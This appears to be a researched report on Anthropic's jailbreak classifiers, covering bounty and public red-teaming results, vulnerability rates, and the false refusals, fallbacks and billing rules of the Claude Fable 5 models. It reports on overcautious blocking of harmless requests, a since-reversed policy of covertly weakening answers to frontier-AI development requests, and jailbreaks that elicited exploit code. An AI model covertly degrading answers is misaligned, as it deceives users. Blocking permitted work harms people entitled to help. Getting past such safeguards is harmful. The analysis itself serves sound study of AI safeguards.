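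### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded against questions about chemical weapons. It reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort over a week. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, the 339 had already got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, so more people presumably tried.

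Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. The successful participants each needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Because all the successes came near the end, a longer challenge would probably have produced more.

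The invited participants in the earlier bounty averaged about 26 hours per active person, less than the fastest successful participant needed in the public challenge, so many may have stopped too early. The results of the two programmes are also statistically compatible, because if attackers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they would have a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. Anthropic's 2026 post says that a "bug bounty program" for the first classifiers found one universal jailbreak, which probably refers to the public challenge.

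Participants had some advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader showed them when an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic found that a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, and it regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one question short.

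### How much a jailbreak helps an attacker

An attack that passes the rubric may still produce poor answers. In the public challenge, the average passing scores on the eight questions add up to 38.7, which is 69% of the helpful-only model's total of 55.95. Anthropic describes the helpful-only scores as "consistently much higher", but the jailbreaks scored higher on the second question, with 4.8 compared with 4.4.

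Cunningham and colleagues directly measured how much ability a model loses under a jailbreak by applying two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 on GPQA questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%, and the second jailbreak left little of the model's scientific ability. The gap between the two results is a reason for concern, because an attacker may find a third jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

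Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak helped people write a plan for acquiring a virus. It divided 24 people with scientific or technical training but no biology experience into three equal groups. One group had only internet search, another had a helpful-only model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the others, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the internet-search group.

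With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. The jailbreak group had technical problems at first and got an extra day to make up for them. Anthropic also warns against assuming that every jailbreak weakens a model this much.

In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale that scores cyberattack jailbreaks on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they work on, how much effort they take to use, and how easy they are to obtain. The total sets a minimum severity from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 however many tasks it covers, so the jailbreak in the virus trial might have scored very low on a similar scale for biology.

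### The 50-step model

Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much their classifiers might reduce an attacker's chance of completing a long project. Every step has to succeed, and the steps are independent. With an unguarded model, each step has a 95% chance of success. With the guarded model, the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer, based on the best participant's six out of ten, and otherwise gets a partial answer that works half the time:

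chance per step = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77

The chance of success over 50 steps is 0.95^50, or 7.7%, without classifiers and 0.77^50, or about 0.0002%, with them, which is about a 36,000-fold reduction. The paper gives a median reduction of 100,000-fold from repeated random runs of the model.

A median can differ a lot from this calculation. In a typical run, the attacker gets 30 detailed answers and 20 partial ones, which reduces the chance of success by a factor of 1.9^20, or about 380,000. A few lucky attackers get detailed answers more often, which brings the average reduction down to a factor of 36,000. The published figure is between the two and is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

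The result depends much more on the assumption that an attacker gets one try at each step. The researchers acknowledge that real people could recover from some errors by asking again. The next table shows how the result changes if attackers notice every failure and each new attempt has the same chance of success, independent of earlier attempts.

| Attempts allowed per step | Chance per step, unguarded | Chance per step, guarded | Reduction over 50 steps |
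|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | About 36,000-fold |
| 2 | 99.75% | 94.71% | About 13-fold |
| 3 | 99.99% | 98.78% | About 1.8-fold |

Almost all of the reduction disappears if the attacker gets two retries at every step, though that is a generous assumption, since some failures waste months or injure the attacker, and a new answer may repeat the old mistake. The model supports the idea that unreliable answers matter more in a long project, but the researchers call the 100,000-fold figure illustrative, and it is not evidence of how much the classifiers reduce real risk.

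### Comparing the four systems in 2026

For the later red-teaming programmes, Cunningham and colleagues count high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This standard is lower than the one for a universal jailbreak. Nine reports in the 2025 bounty described attacks that got answers to at least seven of ten questions, so they would have been close to meeting the high-risk standard.

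The researchers divide the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries, because some systems faced far more attempts than others. The counts are so small that chance could have changed the rates considerably. The last column of the table gives exact 95% intervals, assuming discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare, independent events.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
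|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system, with a probe first | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

If the final system's true rate were at the top of its interval, attackers would find an average of 5.6 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries and would have a 2.5% chance of finding one or none. The intervals for the oldest and final systems overlap widely. Overlap alone does not rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If the two systems had the same true rate, the final system would have one or none of the 14 vulnerabilities found across both about 15% of the time.

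There is somewhat better evidence that the three newer systems, which all read the reply together with the request, are better as a group than the oldest system, though the ranking among the three is little more than a guess. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result that good would occur by chance only about 4.5% of the time if they were no better than the oldest system.

The intervals don't include the uncertainty from differences between the programmes. The systems guarded three different Claude models. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with rubrics, and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrow ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the change of model matters little, because the classifiers account for most of the robustness.

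The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. Attackers sent about 114 queries an hour to the final system, and a participant who runs a script can add thousands with little work. More automation would lower the vulnerability rate even if the classifier were no better.

The discovery times are also hard to compare. The final system's single vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which the researchers describe as the highest minimum time for any system. But that minimum comes from one discovery, while a system with 13 vulnerabilities had 13 chances for one to be found quickly.

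### Experts outside the bounty

Bounty participants found four attacks on the oldest system that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives, after an average of 27 self-reported hours. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. For the two-stage cascade, Cunningham and colleagues say that no attack got answers to all eight questions with detail similar to an unguarded model's. That standard is harder for attackers to meet, so an attack on the cascade may still have got all eight answers with half the detail.

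According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had not found them in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues do not identify the outside experts, though they thank the British and American government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for testing various versions.

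Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours red teaming the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak, even at half the detail. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to one discovery per 580 hours, or about one week of work by 15 people. This calculation assumes that future attackers are like the bounty participants. Given what happened to the cascade, experts with automated tools might have succeeded against the final system.

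### What the assurance cost

Anthropic paid $95,000 in the first bounty, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. The public challenge paid $55,000 to four winners, or about $15 per estimated hour. These figures leave out staff time and computing. Anthropic got more than two working years of effort from the first bounty at that price mainly because most participants earned little or nothing.

Anthropic calculated a pay rate of $520 an hour, based on a top reward of $26,000 in May 2025 and about 50 hours of work for a good universal jailbreak. That rate assumes the attacker succeeds, which makes the pay look much better. A skilled person with a one-in-ten chance of winning would expect $52 an hour, which may not be enough to attract the best attackers.

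The top reward has since risen to $35,000. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the ongoing programme covers only biological threats, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also accepts reports of cyberattack jailbreaks through HackerOne. The company pays outside firms to look for jailbreaks on black markets, because someone who can sell a jailbreak for more than the bounty has little reason to report it.

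A skilled person who needs 30 to 50 hours to break such a system could do it in about a week of full-time work, at least if they get feedback as good as the participants had. Anthropic allowed for such attacks in its 2025 safety case. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on at most 10% to 20% of days, and relied on finding and fixing them quickly.

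## False refusals in a commercial product: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It expected attackers to find some jailbreaks, so it deliberately also blocked requests that were probably harmless, to leave more room for error. Over the next five months it loosened some of the blocks, tightened others and changed who pays for them.

### The safeguards at launch

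Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to everyone and limits Mythos 5 to approved organisations. The first of these were the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for companies that defend important software. In its launch post, Anthropic said Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models adds a fourth subject, the development of frontier language models.

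When one of these classifiers flags a request in Claude's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model at the time, automatically answers instead of Fable 5. A notice shows the user which model replied. Developers who use the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

The cyber safeguard is a cascade of a probe and a language-model classifier, like the one Anthropic tested in December 2025. To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges about cyberattacks and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about. It then repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teaming systems. Anthropic had left these automated attacks out of its later 2025 classifier, partly because they made the data noisier, so it has either solved the noise problem or accepted some extra false refusals.

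Anthropic tested the safeguards on ExploitBench, which asks a model to build attacks on the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns, so the model had usually done some work before the block. A developer whose harmless task triggers the same classifier can also lose access to Fable 5 partway through the task.

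The biology safeguard was much less selective. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but at launch Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic was worried about well-funded attackers and about the model's growing skill at practical science. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner.

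### What "less than 5% of sessions" counts

Anthropic said on the day of release that the safeguards trigger, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. The data therefore presumably came from testing and early customers, whose work may not resemble that of other users.

The figure is easy to misread. thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, describes the safeguards as firing "something like 5% of the time on your natural set of queries". But a session can contain many queries, and a single flag is enough to count the whole session. If each query has the same independent chance q of a flag, then 5% of sessions with n queries will contain at least one flag when:

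q = 1 − 0.95^(1/n)

| Queries per session | Share of queries flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 20 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.05% |

At 100 queries per session, the figure would match the 0.05% of queries that Anthropic reported for its weapons classifiers in January, but at ten queries per session it would be 0.5%. The launch post does not give the length of a session, so nobody outside Anthropic can convert one rate into the other.

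Real flags are not independent. A session about toxins may produce several, which would push the share of flagged queries above the values in the table. The fallback lowers that share, because Claude's apps stay on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, so Fable 5 receives no more queries that could be flagged. The user still gets a weaker model for the remaining answers.

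The two rates also measure different things. The 0.05% is the rate of flags for CBRN weapons in a shadow deployment, where flags did not block answers. The 5% covers several much broader subjects in a live product and includes harmless biology questions that Anthropic intended to reroute. The hundredfold gap is therefore poor evidence that the classifiers had become less accurate.

### Complaints about harmless work

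Users began reporting odd blocks as soon as Fable 5 came out. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report about a session whose only user input was "hello!". Other customers reported blocks while editing an application security architect's résumé, and others asked Anthropic to allow work on laboratory management software that was unrelated to research. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

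Individual complaints show what kinds of error occur but not how common they are. The "hello" block may have had a cause the customer could not see. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and content from connected services. The customer said no code or files were present, which leaves stored memory, standing instructions or a classifier mistake as possible causes.

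The "cancer" complaint is different because Anthropic had chosen to reroute most biology, and may have trained the classifier to block questions about cancer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, a company can lower its false-positive rate by intending to block more, which wouldn't help someone with a harmless question about cancer.

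According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score would have reflected Opus 4.8 more than Fable 5. Although the safeguards trigger less than 5% of the time on average, they can evidently trigger every time for whole categories of work.

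Some people who liked the model also thought its safeguards were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

### The safeguard users could not see

The biggest dispute was over the classifier that detected requests for help with frontier AI development. In the original system card, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers to these requests without telling the user. The company was worried about speeding up other developers, whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well guarded. It said the classifier had narrow targets, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips.

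Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but thezvi quotes it. The system could alter the user's prompt, steer the model's activations or apply a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to at least 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than average, so the real share may have been much lower, though still above 0.03%.

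A hidden safeguard is harder to evade, because a mediocre answer, like a silent flag, gives attackers little feedback. But a hidden false positive is worse for the person affected than an open refusal. A researcher with a harmless request does not know that anything went wrong, and so has no reason to rephrase it, try another model or report the error to Anthropic.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, told followers it was "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. His objection applies equally to a visible block. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted the reverse, with the leading lab giving up such use of its own model and everyone else keeping it.

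Anthropic reversed the policy about a day after launch. It told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers to respond to new threats. Visible fallbacks could well contribute to that, because they let people test where a classifier's boundary lies, and Anthropic may then need to block more harmless requests. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

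### Suspension and a stricter classifier

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

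Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company has an interest in playing the report down. Still, if Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration, the report is weak evidence that the technique gave access to Fable 5's most dangerous skills.

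In Anthropic's view, the Amazon technique had reached only the safety margin, its term for requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway. The margin exists partly so that an attack that gets slightly past the classifiers unlocks only things that did not much need blocking. The attacker would have to get much further to reach seriously harmful help. Anthropic had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. This protection also causes false refusals for users with harmless requests.

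Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say in the announcement how much more often. The quick patch in Anthropic's 2025 test had a similar side effect.

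By Anthropic's own account, programmers face more interruptions so that the product can block something a much smaller model could do. This is hard to justify on safety grounds alone and makes more sense as a formal or informal condition of getting the product back on sale.

### Loosening the biology rules in August

On 6 August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a retrained version. The company had first spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, with advice from internal and external experts, to specify in detail which harmless uses were exempt. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products in testing.

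Fable 5 could now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and biology courses, and help healthcare professionals with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking had become a running joke, and quoted one observer's quip that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

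The 85% reduction applies only to fallbacks about biology. Its effect on the total depends on what share of fallbacks were about biology before the change, which the announcement does not give. The next table assumes that 5% of sessions had a fallback before the change, that each of those sessions had fallbacks about only one subject, and that the number of sessions with biology fallbacks also fell by 85%.

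| Biology's share of affected sessions | Sessions with a fallback after the change |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 1.6% |

The 85% figure also combines the effects of two changes. The new rules permit more, and the new classifier is supposed to apply them more accurately. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no catch rate for either version, so readers can't tell whether the new one misses more.

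### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September with the same biology safeguards and revised cybersecurity safeguards. The new model lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which seems close to what Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June. Anthropic had built a classifier to stop that technique two months earlier, but apparently decided that much of this work was acceptable.

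Because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks, Anthropic also widened the safety margin. It reported fewer false positives than with Fable 5 at launch, though the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. The improvement is hard to judge from that baseline because the classifier Anthropic added in July had raised the number of harmless requests flagged. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 uses the same kind of two-stage cyber check and also falls back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic sets stricter safeguards on more capable models, so customers who pay for a better model can expect more blocked requests.

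Fable 5.2 came out in November with better test results. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists an input price of $8 per million tokens, down from $10, and an output price of $40, down from $50, but gives no false refusal rate. On its help page for all three Fable models, Anthropic still tells people doing routine security work to expect high fallback rates, and it does not recommend the models for professional biology.

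### Fallback or refusal

A fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 show that how much weaker the answer is depends on the task.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a working attack on Firefox code | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Targets in open-source software that the model could at least crash | 80.0% | 61.5% |
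| Known vulnerabilities reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The switch makes little difference to a security worker who needs to reproduce a known flaw, but it takes away nearly all the help for one who has to show that a flaw is exploitable. It is designed to do the same to attackers. Because a mistaken switch does less harm than a mistaken refusal, Anthropic can also choose a lower threshold. A product that refused outright in up to 5% of sessions would have been much harder to sell.

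thezvi defends the arrangement by asking what customers would otherwise have had. Anthropic was never going to offer everyone Mythos 5, so the practical alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it all the time. This is persuasive for a person chatting with Claude. It is less so for a company that runs long automated jobs, because a switch of models halfway through can change the results, and Opus has safety systems of its own that may block the request again. Users can turn automatic switching off in the apps, in which case a block pauses the conversation.

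A fallback also needs a second model that is safe to use on the subject. Fable 5.2 sends biology requests to Opus 5 but offensive security requests to the older Opus 4.8, presumably because Opus 5 is too capable at cyberattacks to answer them without safeguards. If each new model needs safeguards, the capability gap between the model customers pay for and the one that handles flagged requests will grow. Requests that try to extract Claude's internal reasoning have no fallback.

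Harmless users who pass OpenAI's extra checks on biological and cybersecurity requests, described earlier, get the original model's answer after a delay, but those who fail don't get a weaker model's answer. OpenAI also has a version of its model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic lists beside Mythos 5.2 in its comparison of test results. This suggests that OpenAI similarly offers a guarded general product and a separate one for security professionals.

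### Who pays for a blocked request

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic told developers that it would not charge them for a refusal that came before any output, or count it against their rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use the service.

Under its current guide, Anthropic now charges for a refusal issued before any output if the classifier flagged biology, frontier AI development or an attempt to extract Claude's reasoning. Refusals for cybersecurity and other harms remain free. All these refusals now count against rate limits. A customer whose request falls back to a second model also pays for that model's answer.

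| Reason for the block | Charge if blocked before any output | Recommended fallback for Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | None | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology | Normal rates | Opus 5 |
| Frontier AI development | Normal rates | Opus 5 |
| Extracting Claude's reasoning | Normal rates | None |

Anthropic says it charges for blocked prompts to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. At Fable 5.2's price, 100,000 blocked prompts of 2,000 tokens each would cost $1,600. This would discourage a hobbyist with a script but hardly a well-funded attacker, since Anthropic itself pays up to $35,000 for a jailbreak. A biologist whose harmless request was blocked would pay about 15 cents for an empty reply if the request were as long as the average input in the 2025 Claude.ai sample.

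The billing rules also suggest that cybersecurity has more false positives than the categories Anthropic charges for, since it charges only where it measures "low volumes of false positives, as of September 2026". A low volume doesn't imply a low rate, however. A classifier could wrongly block half the biologists who use Fable and still produce few false positives if most biologists had already stopped using it. The help page describes the same categories as having the lowest false-positive rates, which would be a stronger claim, but neither page gives a number.

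Anthropic also gives customers a fallback credit to cover the extra cost of switching models. The fallback model starts with nothing cached, and on Fable 5.2, reading 100,000 tokens costs 2 cents from the cache and 80 cents without it. The credit prices the retry as if the conversation had been on the fallback model all along. For about an hour after a switch, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, so the customer does not keep paying for attempts that would probably fail. Those requests never reach Fable 5's classifiers, so a developer who counts only refusals will underestimate how many answers came from the weaker model.

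### Vetted access for professionals

A classifier cannot verify a user's job or permission from the text of a request, so vetting checks them outside the conversation. At launch, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists access to Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The cyber safeguards would stay on so that approval in one field would not remove the safeguards in the other.

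This has since become the Life Sciences Verification Program. A parallel Cyber Verification Program takes applications from security teams. Together, the two programs offer adjusted safeguards on Mythos 5.2 and some other models. A third option is Claude Security, a product for companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code and suggest repairs for a person to review. Customers get the stronger model's help with this defensive task but cannot ask it for anything else.

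Vetted access helps the people whom the safeguards hurt most and lets Anthropic keep the general classifiers strict. It does less for students, independent researchers and others who may struggle to prove who they are or what they are working on. As approved professionals leave the general product, its average fallback rate should drop even if the classifiers don't change.

### Monitoring customers who keep no data

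A real-time classifier can miss an attack spread over many requests. To look for such attacks, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic says it does not train new Claude models on this data, logs each time a person views it, and almost always deletes it after 30 days. The data also helps Anthropic find and reduce false positives.

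Many businesses have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, often because of confidentiality rules. Some organisations that tested Fable 5 withheld their private prompts because of the new policy. For these customers, Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on prompts and replies stored in the customer's own systems. On 24 November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system had entered public beta.

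Until they adopt the new system, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no retained data. Meanwhile, Anthropic presumably relies on the real-time classifiers, and on lighter checks such as Claude's self-assessments if it runs them on this traffic. The new system should make it possible again to connect suspicious requests over time. It may help less with false refusals, because Anthropic's staff can't readily study a wrongly blocked conversation that stays in the customer's cloud unless the customer chooses to send it to them.

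## What outsiders can infer and what the labs withhold

The labs mostly disclose percentages and ratios about their classifiers. Outsiders can draw firm conclusions from some of these about how a company runs its models, but they can't interpret others without a number the lab leaves out, usually the size of the guarded model or the amount of traffic.

| Possible conclusion | Support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
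| Anthropic built classifiers on Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5 | Firm | The researchers name the models |
| Labs can read activations while serving customers | Firm | Three companies describe doing it |
| About 5.5% of traffic reached the second stage of Anthropic's final 2026 system | Firm | Anthropic measured it on live traffic |
| An unnamed internal model is a third the size of Haiku 4.5 | Weaker | Rounded ratio of "size/cost" |
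| One family of classifiers costs 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much as its largest model | Weaker | Nobody outside knows the largest model's size |
| Parameter counts, chips, profit margins, total traffic | None | No absolute figure to start from |

### Conclusions with direct evidence

Cunningham and colleagues name the classifiers and the models those classifiers protected. The oldest pair of classifiers in their 2026 paper protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade protected Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has little reason to misstate this. But the information dates quickly, so readers can't conclude from it that Haiku 4.5 guards Claude Fable 5.2 today.

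There is also good evidence that labs can read activations during live serving. A shadow deployment alone would not show that they can do so in time to stop a reply, because late verdicts do no harm there. Better evidence comes from Fable 5, whose probe is part of a safeguard that interrupts the model, and from OpenAI's activation classifiers, which can intervene while the model is writing a reply.

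Kramár and colleagues at Google report that their findings "informed" the probes now running in Gemini. This establishes that Google uses probes on customers' requests, but not that Gemini uses the design that did best in the paper.

### Sizes given only as ratios

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report the four percentages in the table's fifth row in their 2025 study of reused computation. They describe the model with 25% overhead as having a quarter of the largest model's parameters, so the percentages roughly give each model's size relative to the largest. The others would have about 25, 9, 2 and 0.6 billion parameters if the largest had 100 billion, or about 125, 45, 10 and 3 billion if it had 500 billion. The published results are consistent with either case.

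The internal model in the 2026 cascade is harder to identify because "one-third the size/cost" could refer to its parameter count or its running cost, and the two need not match. The phrase does show that Anthropic runs small language models it does not sell under a product name.

Another unnamed model checked replies in the oldest pair of classifiers. The paper describes it only as smaller than Haiku, but the cost figures put a limit on its size. The pair cost 100 units, and using Haiku 3.5 for both prompts and replies cost 150. If the whole difference comes from the replies, as the researchers' explanation implies, then:

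y × (1 − r) = 50

Here y is the compute Haiku uses to read the replies, and r is the smaller model's compute as a share of Haiku's for the same text. Since y cannot exceed the exchange classifier's total of 150 units, r cannot exceed two-thirds. The same equation implies that y is at least 50, so replies accounted for at least a third of that total.

An outsider can infer little else from the equation. Reading the replies took 56 units if the smaller model used a tenth as much compute as Haiku, and 100 units if it used half as much. An outsider would need one more figure to choose between these estimates.

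### The "commercial reasons" statement

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write, "For commercial reasons, we cannot report architectural details of the XL model," which is their largest. They therefore could not give the true costs of their methods and used illustrative values instead. Asterisks mark the values for two of the probes and the single retrained layer as illustrative.

It may seem odd that the cost of a tiny probe could be a trade secret. But in a plain language model, an exact cost would give away the model's dimensions. Suppose the model has L layers, each producing d activations per token. Retraining one layer and running it beside the original adds about 1/L of the model's arithmetic, so an exact figure discloses L. A linear probe on one layer adds about d/P, where P is the number of parameters. A common rule of thumb for this kind of model is:

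P ≈ 12 × L × d²

A competitor that knew both costs and this rule could solve for L, d and P. Anthropic's reason for withholding the costs therefore makes sense for exact figures, at least if the company wants to keep the size of its models secret.

The illustrative overhead values can't be used to infer how many layers the model has. The method that retrains a single layer has a stated overhead of 4.25%, but it also adds a closing question to the prompt. The suffix probe, which adds a similar question, has an overhead of 3%. Subtracting that 3% leaves 1.25% for the layer itself, which would mean the model has 80 layers if the values were measurements.

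Another passage suggests the model has fewer than 80 layers. The researchers say they retrained 1, 2, 4, 8 and more layers, "up to half of the model's layers", and their results stop at 16. If they kept doubling until the next step would have passed the halfway point, the model has between 32 and 63 layers. With 80 layers, they could also have tried 32. One of these deductions must be wrong, probably the 80-layer one, because it starts from a number marked as illustrative.

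The made-up values do not seem to understate the computation that Anthropic's probes need. For a model with the dimensions of Google's Gemma 3 27B, a probe on one layer would add about 0.00002% to the model's arithmetic. The made-up figure of 0.1% is roughly 5,000 times that. The researchers may have allowed for software overhead, or they may have picked a small round number.

The assumed overheads matter more for the retrained layer, because the study concludes that a probe is the better first stage when total overhead must stay under 5%. The 3% assumed for the closing question depends on prompt length. The question printed in the study's appendix has about 93 words, or some 125 tokens, so it adds 3% to a prompt of about 4,200 tokens. At the much longer average that Anthropic reported for Claude.ai, it would add about 0.6%. The retrained layer's total overhead would then be around 1.9%,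 and a system limited to 5% could escalate 3.1% of prompts instead of 0.75%. The probe might still be the better first stage, but by a smaller margin. Outsiders can test this assumption only because Anthropic published prompt lengths in another paper.

### Borrowing Gemma's dimensions

In the 2026 paper, Anthropic again needed to show that a probe adds almost no computation, and it used the dimensions of Google's Gemma 3 models instead of its own. This is a reasonable workaround because, by the rule of thumb above, a probe that reads every layer adds about 1/(12d) of the model's arithmetic, which is tiny for any large model, however many layers it has.

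Outsiders can also check the Gemma example, which is how the apparent error in its figure for activations per layer was found. Nobody outside Anthropic could find a similar error in a calculation about Claude.

The Gemma example supports a conclusion only about arithmetic, and Reflection AI's test showed that a probe can slow a service far more than one would expect from the arithmetic it adds. To estimate hardware needs from the number of operations, an outsider would have to know which chips Anthropic uses, how much of their capacity it uses and how its software moves the activations.

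### What Google DeepMind leaves out

Kramár and colleagues print the formulas for their probes, but they give the number of activations per layer only as d and say only that they used a layer "from the middle of the model". Their main text describes the instructions that turn Gemini into a classifier as a fixed prompt provided by colleagues, but does not reproduce them. The team tried eight other prompts without significant improvement, so the wording may not affect the results much.

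The paper discloses the error weights described earlier. It also reports that the AlphaEvolve search used somewhat different weights because the search began early in the project.

The chart comparing accuracy with compute could still mislead readers. Three of the probes use almost the same amount of compute, so the researchers multiplied the plotted values for two of them by 1.25 to keep the points apart. The caption explains this, but anyone who read the values off the axis alone would overestimate the compute those two probes use by 25%.

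The most important omission is how often Google's live probes flag real requests. Anthropic publishes this rate for its own system. Google's false alarm rates come from test sets, and its "overtriggering" set mixes user traffic, stripped of personal details, with capability tests and synthetic prompts written for other purposes. A 1% error rate on that mixture could correspond to a much higher or lower rate on Gemini's real traffic. Even with the live rate, outsiders couldn't calculate how many people are affected without knowing how many requests Gemini receives.

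### The few absolute numbers

Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists about 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025, of which about 1,700 (roughly 3%) succeeded. That rate does not measure the share of bans that were mistaken. Anthropic publishes no matching count of harmless requests that its misuse classifiers blocked.

A much larger number comes from a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report, covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. Over those eleven months, the 133 million chats average about 400,000 a day.

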